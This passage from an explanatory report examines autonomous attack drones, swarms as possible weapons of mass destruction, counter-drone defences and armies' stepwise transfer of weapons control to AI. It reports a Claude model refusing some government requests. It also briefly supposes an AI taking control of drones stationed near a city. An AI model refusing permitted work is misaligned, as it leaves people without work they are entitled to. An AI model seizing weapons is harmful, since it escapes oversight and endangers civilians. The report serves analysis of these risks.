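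People are still involved mainly to tell friend from enemy. Soldiers on both sides wear camouflage, use similar vehicles and put out decoys, and their positions are often close together. Choussat thinks that for now only humans can reliably distinguish a camouflaged ally from an enemy. An analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) says an error during a long unsupervised flight could make the drone a threat to its own side or to civilians, and he expects operators to remain for at least the medium term. These problems would do little to restrain an attacker who had no troops in the area and did not care about civilians. This is central to Choussat's case that drones could become weapons of mass destruction.

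A weapon without a crew may still have a human operator. In April 2026, Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. CSIS noted that in a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control throughout.

### Claimed cases of fully autonomous attack

To show that a weapon attacked autonomously, investigators need evidence that nobody was steering it and that its software picked the target. Wreckage can show fairly well that nobody was steering, but it is weaker evidence that the software picked the target, because a drone without a radio may have flown to a location that a person had stored in it.

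The best-known case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition used in Libya in 2020. In 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that such weapons had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that they were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that Haftar's opponents had used loitering munitions against his troops. It did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, or had killed anybody while doing so. The manufacturer later said that the drone could not attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. Many news reports went well beyond what the panel wrote and presented the case as the first killing by an autonomous robot.

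The evidence about Russia's V2U is better, because Ukrainian specialists have taken several apart. They found a commercial minicomputer and software that compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. These show that the V2U can navigate on its own. Ukrainian intelligence also concludes that it can select targets, which is probably right given the hardware and software. But this doesn't show that it has done so, and the account of the V2U comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Choussat, who does not tend to play down the danger, calls it semiautonomous.

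The strongest case so far is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the *New York Times* investigated. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, according to Hindustan Times' summary. One missed whatever it was aiming at, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Three of them died: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48.

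Investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas that would have let an operator communicate with them. Two of the drones contained an unencrypted minicomputer, so specialists could read the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. The code makes this case stronger than the others, because a drone that only had to reach a stored location would not need a list of objects to look for. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the *New York Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

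Some of the account is still inference. Investigators think the drone was heading for propane tanks, because its software had been trained to recognize them and there were some at the petrol station, but nobody can observe which target it selected in its last seconds. People had also sent it to that petrol station, so the software was selecting only among objects in a small area that a human had already chosen. The deaths occurred because the drone missed its target, so the attack is stronger evidence that an army was willing to use such a weapon near civilians than that the weapon worked.

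An earlier case may have involved deliberate killing. *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian news report, relays a *New Scientist* article in which a Ukrainian manufacturer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers without human intervention. If this is true, it is closer to the popular idea of a killer robot than anything at Zaporizhzhia. The evidence is Kokhanovskyi's word, and he sells autonomous systems and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting.

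Ukraine's Hornet drones are another borderline case. Experts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) say operators launch them towards an area more than 100 miles away, where the drones find and track Russian military vehicles. The experts' descriptions don't make clear whether a person approves the final attack. According to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry on drones, says both sides are still in the early stages of testing software in combat that chooses a target and decides to attack it. This fits the other evidence that fully autonomous attacks have very probably happened but account for a tiny share of the deaths drones cause.

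### The strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones to attack bombers at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials later told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. The lower estimate fits the published satellite images better. Even by that estimate, the attack was very cheap for the damage it did, since the drones would have cost less than $300,000 at five times Choussat's price. Russia cannot simply replace most of the bombers it lost, because it no longer builds them.

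The drones were a small part of the effort. Zelensky said that the operation took a year, six months and nine days and that each drone had its own pilot. People inside Russia also had to prepare the attack without the authorities noticing. According to the security service, software could take over when a drone lost its connection, but humans had chosen the targets long before.

An AI able to fly the drones could have replaced the 117 pilots, but it would still have needed people on the ground. It might also have shortened the planning, although much of that time presumably went on secrecy and physical preparation. The attack succeeded partly because Russia had left valuable aircraft in the open and did not expect it. Militarnyi reports that Ukraine has rarely been able to repeat its most complex operations, and Russian air defences have generally improved after each new kind of attack.

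The damage also depended on the target. A bomber full of fuel is large, stationary and easy to damage with a small weapon. The same number of drones would have done far less than $7 billion of damage to most other targets. The strike is weak evidence about how many people 117 drones could kill, because Ukraine was not trying to kill people with them.

### Attacks on civilians

The war killed at least 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218 in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Casualties were 63 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025. The mission counts only cases it can verify, so the true figures are probably higher. It counts casualties from short-range drones, mostly FPV drones, separately from those caused by the long-range drones that Russia fires together with missiles.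 *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026) gives yearly figures for short-range drones, and Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives their figures for the first half of 2026.

| Civilian casualties of short-range drones in Ukraine | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 |
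| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

The increase is steep, but short-range drones still cause a much smaller share of civilian deaths than of military casualties. In October 2026 they killed 68 of the 372 civilians who died (18 per cent), while long-range missiles and drones killed 177 and glide bombs 92. On 2 November, heavy bombs hit a school in the village of Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect aid. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), Ukrainian authorities announced 72 deaths, more than the number of civilians short-range drones killed across the country in all of October.

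FPV drones usually kill a few people at a time. In April 2026, for example, an attack on a market in Nikopol killed five people and an attack on a city bus killed four. The drones have a larger effect on how people live. Farmers in one district near the front now harvest three to five hectares a day instead of 30 because they fear attacks in the fields, according to Bluewin's *UN* (2026).

In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. In most of these attacks a pilot was watching through a camera and could often see that the target was a civilian. Human control did not protect these civilians, because the people directing the drones intended to hit them.

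Ukrainian drones have also killed civilians. Bluewin reports that public sources suggest Ukrainian attacks of all kinds killed about 250 people in Russia in the first half of 2026. The UN cannot verify this figure because it has no access to Russia.

Drones have killed far more people per attack in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since 2023. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. In December, strikes that hit a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi killed 114 people, 63 of them children, according to the World Health Organization. Neither attack required autonomy. So many people died because both sides have larger military drones, which can do far more damage than an FPV drone, and the strikes hit crowded places with little or no air defence.

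The wars in the Middle East show how much defences matter. In October 2023, drones attacked a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing at least 89 people, including cadets' relatives, according to the Syrian health ministry. Iran launched around a thousand drones during its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, and Israel reported stopping nearly all of them. Ballistic missiles caused almost all of the deaths in Israel. In Gaza, Israel has used armed drones alongside crewed aircraft and artillery, but the main casualty counts do not separate deaths by weapon.

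### Attacks on infrastructure

Drones that attack infrastructure do not have to find or recognize people, and a few hits can affect millions. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and briefly halted about half of the country's oil production. Apparently nobody died, and most of the output returned within weeks. In May 2025, drones hit fuel depots and a power station in Port Sudan, the Sudanese government's temporary capital and the entry point for much of the country's aid.

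Russia's campaign against Ukraine's energy system is larger and has lasted much longer. It intensified again in October 2026, when missile and drone attacks damaged electricity and heating across Ukraine, interrupted the water supply in some cities and led the government to ration power. UN monitors described the strikes on Kyiv in early December as among the most intense since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Three days of daylight drones*). Ukraine has also used long-range drones against Russian energy facilities, some more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, according to TechRadar.

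After four years of attacks, the grid still works, though badly, because engineers repair it between strikes and neighbouring countries supply electricity and spare parts. Nobody knows how many people have died because of the power cuts. A patient who dies in an unheated flat would probably not appear in the UN's count, which records people whom weapons kill or injure directly.

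## Whether drone swarms could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction

Small drones in Ukraine usually kill a few people at a time, and most need a pilot. Researchers were arguing years before the full-scale war about what would happen once software replaced the pilots, and much of that argument began with a short film.

### *Slaughterbots* and the reply to it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, narrated the film and presented it at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, a company sells palm-sized drones that recognize their victims' faces, and an executive boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and students. *Are Drone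 Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) puts the film's views at more than 70 million by the end of 2018.

The executive's price is far too low. Killing 250,000 people in a city of 500,000 for $25 million would allow only $100 per victim, even if every drone hit its target. A basic FPV drone costs several times that, and most miss. But Russell was more concerned with the number of weapons than with their price. Kallenborn quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

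A month later, Paul Scharre replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he worked. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

Scharre did not deny that the technology existed. He even thought that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that no government could prevent it, according to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). He objected to four other assumptions:

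1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. There are no effective defences against them.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best and some of them fanciful. He wrote that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reprints much of their reply. Their central claim is that a few people can launch any number of weapons that need no supervision, which they call "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Autonomy does remove the need for pilots, but people still have to buy the drones, store them, charge them and bring them within range. Ukraine's strike on Russian air bases used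 only 117 drones and still took a year and a half to prepare.

By 2019 the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Russell said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that a working prototype was already within reach and that the real barrier was mass production. He therefore wanted a treaty with inspections, which might detect a factory but would not detect someone building a few drones. He also said that the Swiss government had built some of these weapons and found that they worked. The Swiss test examined only whether so small a weapon could kill, not whether a drone could find its victim.

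### The disputed points since the war in Ukraine

Russell and his colleagues were mostly right about mass production. They expected an arms race to make small armed drones cheaper and far more numerous, and Ukraine alone now buys millions a year. But the American Switchblade, their example of a weapon in production, costs much more than the drones that armies ended up buying in bulk.

Scharre's doubt, however, was about purpose. Armies buy these drones to attack soldiers and vehicles, nearly all of them need a pilot, and there is no public evidence that any government has stockpiled tiny autonomous drones for killing civilians. But Russian pilots in the Kherson region have hunted civilians with ordinary FPV drones. A government that already owned a million of these could decide to use them in this way without building a new kind of factory, though it would need better software.

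Both sides overstated their case about defences. The reply to Scharre compared small drones to the German bombers of the Blitz. By its figures, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective against those bombers after 40,000 sorties. Ukraine does far better. On one night in June 2026, only about one in twenty of the long-range drones Russia launched hit anything. Chicken wire has not solved the problem either. Ukrainians have hung nets over many roads and streets near the front, but short-range drones still kill civilians there every month.

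In discussing whether terrorists could obtain such weapons, Russell and his colleagues pointed out that the Islamic State had a budget of about $2 billion in 2015. One per cent of that would buy 40,000 basic drones at $500 each. Very few groups are that rich, and even those would need to find a seller. Piloted drones have spread, though. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul, according to Kallenborn, and armed groups from Myanmar to the Sahel have since started using them. Scharre therefore seems too confident that governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, at least in the case of piloted drones. There is not enough evidence to say whether the same is true of autonomous drones.

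His fourth point has held up best, since no terrorist group is known to have launched even hundreds of drones at once. In January 2018, Syrian rebels made an early attempt at a massed attack, sending homemade drones against Russian bases. Kallenborn puts the number of drones at 13, though his article for the Modern War Institute says ten, and Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* says 31. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, and Kallenborn could not find independent confirmation. Autonomy would make such attacks easier because a group would no longer have to train and coordinate pilots, but it would help much less with buying and hiding thousands of drones.

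### Why Kallenborn classes some swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In a study for the U.S. Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, Kallenborn asks why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from other weapons, rather than choosing among the many official definitions of a weapon of mass destruction. He finds three reasons: the amount of harm they cause, moral objections to them, and the unusual way they cause harm.

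Drone swarms clearly fail the third test, because their weapons are ordinary ones. Nobody needs a vaccine or a gas mask against them.

They pass the first, he argues, because there is no obvious limit to their size. A swarm of 10,000 drones, each with large bombs and missiles, would exceed any threshold for mass casualties. That is true, but it would be equally true of 10,000 crewed bombers. What distinguishes the swarm is that it might need few people and little money, and that depends on how many drones get through. If N drones attack, defences and faults stop a share p of them, and each of the others kills k people on average, the number of deaths is

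N × (1 − p) × k.

Suppose k is 1, so that each drone that succeeds kills one person. If 95 per cent of the drones fail, an attacker needs 20,000 of them to kill a thousand people, and at $500 each the aircraft would cost $10 million. If 99 per cent fail, the attacker needs 100,000, which would cost $50 million. A state could afford either, so cost alone does not seem to put thousands of deaths out of reach. Extinction would cost far more. Turchin roughly estimates at least $300 billion, even with drones that never miss.

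Coordination also gets harder as a swarm grows. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn cited Intel's light shows as evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge, since the company flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But in his own study, he notes that the drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics display were not a true swarm, because they followed programmed paths and did not communicate. Flying programmed paths in an empty sky is far easier than coordinating drones that must react to losses under fire.

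There is still little combat evidence about true swarms. Viveros Álvarez's *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* identifies Israel as the first country to use one openly, in May 2021, but those drones located Hamas fighters for other weapons to strike. The lack of evidence matters less for attacks on civilians than for battles, because coordination mainly helps drones to overcome defences and divide up targets. Thousands of drones acting separately against an undefended crowd might often attack the same victims and still kill a great many people.

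Kallenborn separates fully autonomous swarms from other swarms by the moral test of whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Poison gas fails because it drifts, and a nuclear weapon fails because its explosion is too large to confine to soldiers. A swarm whose operators approve each target avoids this problem, but he doubts that operators could do so for a very large swarm. Assigning an operator to each of tens of thousands of armed drones would be infeasible, so the swarm would have to choose its own targets, and software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

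Kallenborn treats this as a limit of current technology. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do, partly because robots could take the risk of holding fire when in doubt. Kallenborn thinks this possible in the long run but replies that armies would still not want to lose valuable machines. He also accepts that the danger to civilians depends on where a weapon is used. A South Korean gun turret that can select targets is fairly safe for civilians because it stays in a demilitarized zone that they rarely enter, whereas a drone can fly elsewhere.

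The drones in *Slaughterbots*, which began the debate, fit this test poorly. Scharre noted that they are fairly discriminating because they recognize individual faces. A swarm that killed only the members of one political party would be horrifying, but not indiscriminate in Kallenborn's sense. The ability to discriminate makes a weapon safer only if the person choosing the targets wants to spare civilians.

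Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who advised the United Nations on AI, would class any large enough swarm as a weapon of mass destruction. She argues that nobody could meaningfully control thousands of drones, and that one drone's mistake could spread to the others, so that if one mistook a school bus for a military target, the rest might attack school buses too. Her legal argument is weaker, because the United Nations definition she cites covers future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to atomic, radioactive, chemical or biological ones, and a few thousand small drones would fall far short of an atomic bomb. The comparison with chemical weapons is more plausible, since many of them have killed relatively few people.

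Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have practical effects. Two treaties prohibit such weapons in orbit and on the seabed without defining them exactly, and Kallenborn would like governments to apply both to autonomous swarms. But the classification does not indicate how many people a swarm could kill, which depends mostly on the number of drones and the defences against them.

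### Choussat's argument that only integration and will are missing

Choussat makes the most direct recent case that drones could cause mass casualties without a technological breakthrough. It has four steps:

1. Armies still use pilots mainly to tell friend from enemy and to find the weak points of armoured vehicles.
2. Someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately can do without all this. The drone only has to recognize a human being and reach them.
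3. Machines that can do so already exist. Since at least 2022, drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there, which helps soldiers to locate hostages and search tunnels.
4. What remains is to fit these abilities into a small, cheap aircraft, and to find someone willing to use it.

The first two steps are persuasive, but the third holds only for demonstrations and expensive equipment. The drones that search buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat reasons that a drone that never has to return could manage with simpler sensors and less computing power, and he expects it to cost a few thousand dollars, either now or within years. No manufacturer has publicly shown that it can meet that price, but it is a reasonable guess given how cheap cameras and processors have become. At $5,000 each, the 20,000 drones in the earlier calculation would cost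 $100 million, which a poor state could afford but very few terrorist groups could.

"Integration" involves a lot of work, however, because abilities that work separately may fail in combination in rain, in the dark or against a closed door. Ukraine and Russia have had a very strong incentive to perfect autonomous attack, yet in 2025 some Ukrainian commanders still preferred a human pilot to automated last-mile guidance whenever they had a video feed. Their task was harder than the one Choussat describes, so this is only partial evidence against him, but it suggests that turning a good demonstration into a dependable weapon can take years, even in wartime. Choussat allows that cheap swarms might take 5, 10 or 15 years to become universally available.

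As far as the public record shows, no one is producing the weapon that Choussat calls ideal, a miniature drone designed to hunt people by itself. He makes a good case that engineers could build it from available parts, but he does not show that an attacker, human or AI, could obtain and use one today.

### Would swarms deter anyone?

Kallenborn judges swarms by how much harm they can do, whether defences are available, how stealthy they are and how long they can keep threatening an area. Swarms score very high on harm, and he thinks they could be highly effective against infantry and crowds of civilians, which usually lack air defences.

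But he expects them to be a poor strategic deterrent (a threat of damage grave enough to stop another state from attacking). A deterrent works only if the enemy believes it will function when needed. There are many ways to stop drones, including ordinary anti-aircraft weapons, and an enemy might disrupt the software that coordinates them. Large swarms are also noisy and visible, so they give warning. He adds that one survey found 537 counter-drone systems on the market, which indicates how much interest there was but not how many of the systems worked.

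Choussat reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The United States and China would probably build autonomous swarms first but gain little from them, because they already have nuclear weapons. A weaker state could gain a way to threaten a superpower's cities. He thinks swarms would work better for this than chemical weapons, which are hard to spread over a whole city, or biological weapons, which act slowly and might infect the country that released them.

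The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. Kallenborn compares swarms mainly with nuclear weapons, and Choussat compares them with what a state might use if it had no nuclear weapons. A swarm could be a poor substitute for a nuclear missile and still be the best weapon a small state can get. Their real disagreement is about reliability. Choussat assumes that a swarm could dependably paralyse a city, but an enemy with good air defences would have reason to doubt that.

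Recent experience supports Kallenborn's view, though not decisively. Iran had one of the world's largest drone arsenals in June 2025, but Israel attacked anyway and then stopped nearly all of the drones Iran sent in return. Those drones were large and had to fly a long way over hostile territory, so they were easier to stop than small drones released nearby would be. Still, the episode shows that a large drone arsenal does not by itself deter a well-defended opponent.

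Drone swarms might be more useful for deterring an invasion than for threatening distant cities, because small drones have been far better at stopping armies from moving than at striking far from home. A weak state might therefore get more security from using them on its own border. But Choussat worries that if every small country kept such weapons ready, minor regional conflicts could become extremely lethal. He attributes much of the restraint in the nuclear age to how few governments could build the bomb. That seems right, since deterrence among many nervous governments with cheap weapons would probably be less stable than it was between two superpowers.

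### Objections to the mass-attack scenario

Critics of Choussat's argument point out that anyone who wants to kill civilians already has cheaper options. Terrorists can use rifles or drive lorries into crowds. States have artillery and bombs, and in Ukraine a single attack with heavy bombs has killed more civilians than short-range drones killed in a typical month. Choussat replies that drones would threaten many more people for a given amount of cargo, and that the terror they cause would attract some groups even if drones were inefficient.

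The objection is strong for small attacks and for states with air forces, but weaker for a group that wants to kill thousands. The deadliest lorry attack of recent years, in Nice in 2016, killed 86 people, and using more attackers would raise the risk of discovery. Autonomous drones might let a few people kill far more. Terrorists have shown little interest in building such drones, partly because lorries and rifles are available, but they might still use ready-made ones.

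Another objection is that the plotters could be caught before they attack. Intelligence services have a fairly good record of catching groups that have to coordinate, and a plot involving thousands of weapons would leave many traces, such as orders, storage, transport and people who talk. Ukraine did prepare its attack on the air bases inside Russia without being caught, but a professional intelligence service ran that operation, and it used far fewer drones than a mass-casualty attack would need. Choussat accepts that terrorists would not be the first to acquire such weapons, but expects them to buy the weapons later, as they buy guns now. If so, police would have fewer chances to notice the preparation, because the group would need neither engineers nor a workshop.

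Some critics doubt that a small group could develop the weapon, because the group would have to test the drones repeatedly, and its flights and failures would be hard to hide. Kallenborn similarly expected that for some time only advanced militaries would develop sophisticated swarms. Choussat answers that states will develop the weapon and the results will spread, as happened with long-range drones. Iran developed the Shahed, and the Houthi movement in Yemen later used drones of Iranian design. Sanctions have also failed to deprive Russia of the electronics it needs, because many of the parts are ordinary consumer goods.

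Choussat has the stronger argument here in the long run. Testing is a serious obstacle for the first developer, but a much smaller one for those who follow, because software can be copied. The need for testing therefore gives governments time, and how much depends on how well the first owners guard their software. An AI able to write and test such software in simulation might shorten the delay, though it would still need real flights to find what the simulation had missed.

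The last objection is that the drones would be hard to get to a city. Small drones can fly only for minutes, so an attacker must bring them close, past border controls or air defences. A state attacking from outside would face the defences that already stop most long-range drones and many missiles. Choussat doubts that border checks would catch everything, and the raid on the Russian bases supports his view. But the chance of discovery rises with the number of drones, and one seizure could expose the whole plan or provoke retaliation. Getting the drones into range is probably the strongest practical obstacle for a foreign attacker, but it would not hinder a government attacking people on its own territory, or an AI that had gained control of drones already stationed near a city.

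### What counter-drone measures can stop

No single measure works against every kind of drone, so armies combine several.

| Measure | Most useful against | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation | Does little to drones that steer and choose targets on board |
| Missiles | Large long-range drones | Expensive, and stocks are small |
| Guns | Slow drones at close range | Short range; stray fire is dangerous in a city |
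| Interceptor drones | Long-range drones on steady courses | Need early warning and many launch sites |
| Lasers | Single drones in clear weather | Engage one target at a time; cloud and rain weaken the beam |
| High-power microwaves | Groups of drones at close range | Short range; buildings absorb the energy |
| Nets and screens | Small drones at a fixed place | Protect only what they cover |

Jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, according to Choussat. But it does not work against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, some of which can now fly up to 40 kilometres. Nor does it work against drones that navigate and find their targets by camera, because they need no outside signal.

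This leaves jammers one target, the links among the drones. A true swarm has to exchange information, and Kallenborn notes that defenders can disrupt those exchanges or feed the swarm false data. Drones that act independently are immune to this, but they cannot share targets or respond together to defences. An attacker would therefore have to choose between coordination and resistance to jamming. That choice is difficult against soldiers but not against unprotected civilians, which is a further reason why losing jamming as a defence matters so much for mass casualties.

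Once jamming fails, the defender has to destroy or physically block each drone, and cost becomes a serious problem. An American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much as a long-range drone. Choussat notes that over the Strait of Hormuz, the United States has spent millions of dollars shooting down drones that cost tens of thousands each. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot down only a few, using missiles that cost far more than their targets.

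Interceptor drones have improved this ratio. Ukraine began using them on a large scale in 2025. They cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000 each, so Ukraine can afford to lose several for every Shahed it brings down. They work well against large drones that follow a predictable course, but a small drone that appears from behind a building a few hundred metres away leaves much less time to respond. The defender must also keep interceptors ready everywhere, because the attacker can concentrate its drones on any one place.

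Directed-energy weapons cost even less per shot. Britain's defence ministry says its DragonFire laser costs about £10 to fire. It says an experimental radio-wave weapon that the British Army tested in 2025 costs 10 pence per shot, has a range of up to one kilometre and stopped more than 100 drones during the trials. In August 2025 the American company Epirus reported that its Leonidas microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones with one pulse.

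These results are impressive, and microwaves look like the best available defense against a true swarm because they can stop many drones at once, whether or not software is flying them. But the results come from trials and were published by a buyer and a seller. The drones took no evasive action, and their makers had little reason to protect the electronics from microwaves. The prices per shot also exclude the weapon itself, which costs millions. No published combat record shows how any of these systems would perform against thousands of small autonomous drones.

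### Protecting a city

Cities are harder to defend against drones than military bases. A base has a boundary, guards and a limited number of targets, and its commander can clear the surroundings, put aircraft under cover and shoot at anything unidentified. In a city, people are everywhere, friendly drones and aircraft fly overhead, and walls hide approaching drones from radar and shield them from microwave weapons. Choussat adds that missed shots and falling wreckage can kill the people the defence is meant to protect.

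A city also has far more area to defend than an air base. A defensive weapon with a range of one kilometre covers at most about three square kilometres, so two or three might protect the important parts of an air base. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres and would need at least 270, even if the circles they cover fitted together perfectly and no buildings were in the way. Interceptor drones reach further, but they depend on radar or other sensors that work poorly between buildings.

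Cities offer some protection, because most people can go indoors, where solid walls and closed windows stop many small drones or at least delay them. To kill thousands in the first minutes, an attack would have to catch people outside or get into many buildings, which is much harder than reaching someone in a field. Choussat argues that survivors could not stay inside for ever, since they would need food, medicine and ambulances. He may overestimate how long small drones would remain dangerous, since batteries run down, bad weather damages motors, and soldiers would begin clearing streets. But even a few days without hospitals could add substantially to the deaths, as has often happened in sieges.

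Nets are a cheap defence against drones. They need no electricity and work equally well whether a human or an AI is flying the drone. Ukraine has covered long stretches of road with them. Covering every street, window and playground in a large city would be much harder, and few cities would try it before an attack.

### New defences

Governments have started to spend much more on defences against drones. Israel's defence ministry delivered the first operational Iron Beam laser to its armed forces in December 2025. In November 2025, Britain ordered the DragonFire laser for its navy in a £316 million contract, with installation on ships due from 2027. The European Commission proposed a shared European drone defence in October 2025, which would start working by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later. The Pentagon set up a joint task force to counter small drones in August 2025, and the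 US federal government gave $250 million for counter-drone equipment to the Washington area and the states hosting the 2026 football World Cup.

Most of this money goes to protecting borders, warships, bases and crowded events. These priorities are sensible, because those are the most likely targets and the easiest to cover. But residential districts still depend on general air defence, which was built to stop fewer, larger aircraft.

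Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2019 that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew, and they have since done so. But governments have mostly waited to buy defences until they saw what drones did to somebody else, and nobody has yet seen a large autonomous attack on a city. Israel and Ukraine, which have years of practice, would probably stop a good part of such an attack. A country facing drones for the first time would have far less equipment and no experience of using it.

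## How armed forces give AI control over weapons, and the rules on it

An AI would not need to steal weapons if an army had already given it control of them. Armed forces have strong reasons to do so. Software can process more reports than any human staff and react faster, and a commander who waits for people to finish an analysis may lose to one who does not. No government has announced that an AI commands its forces, but armies are transferring control in stages, and people do less at each stage.

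### From analysis to command

| Stage | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts and summarizes reports, images and intercepted messages | Decide what the information means and how to act on it |
| Decision support | Proposes targets or courses of action | Approve or reject each proposal |
| Delegated engagement | Selects and attacks targets once someone activates it | Choose the area, the time and the kind of target |
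| Command of many machines | Divides a task among many weapons and coordinates them | Set the objective |

American agencies already use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for intelligence analysis. Anthropic built a version of its model Claude for national security work. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records describe Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Nobody has to approve an AI summary before a colleague uses it, and an analyst who reads the summary instead of the 500 reports behind it cannot see what it left out.

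In March 2025 NATO bought a decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data and marks possible targets for a commander. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The *Washington Post*, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's AI model Claude "in support of" the bombing of Iran in 2026. That phrase could cover anything from translating documents to proposing targets.

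Human approval can involve very little checking at this stage. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking sources, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much checking took place.

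Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that people who receive AI advice in a complex conflict may come to follow it with little deliberation, which would in effect leave the AI in charge. The risk is greater if the same software both proposes a strike and supplies the evidence for it, because the person approving the strike then has no independent way to check the proposal.

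With delegated engagement, a person approves the use of the weapon but not the individual attack. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that whoever activates the weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The Russian drones that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are probably the best-documented recent example. Some older weapons let a crew watch and intervene, but this is a weak safeguard when the crew has only seconds to act. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews could have stopped the missiles, but they trusted the software, which had classified the aircraft as threats.

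Software that commands many machines at once is still at an early stage. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated with each other on when each would strike. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize contest for software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many drones. A person can follow what each of three drones is doing, but a commander of thousands would depend on the software controlling them to report what they were doing.

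An AI that only proposes targets could cause a great many deaths by proposing the wrong ones, but only if people kept acting on its advice. The last two stages matter more for loss of human control because the machines would keep attacking after people stopped agreeing to the attacks.

### Language models in simulated conflicts

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Much of this work concerns nuclear weapons, which fall outside the definition of conventional technology, but it is still some of the best evidence on how readily a model escalates a conflict.

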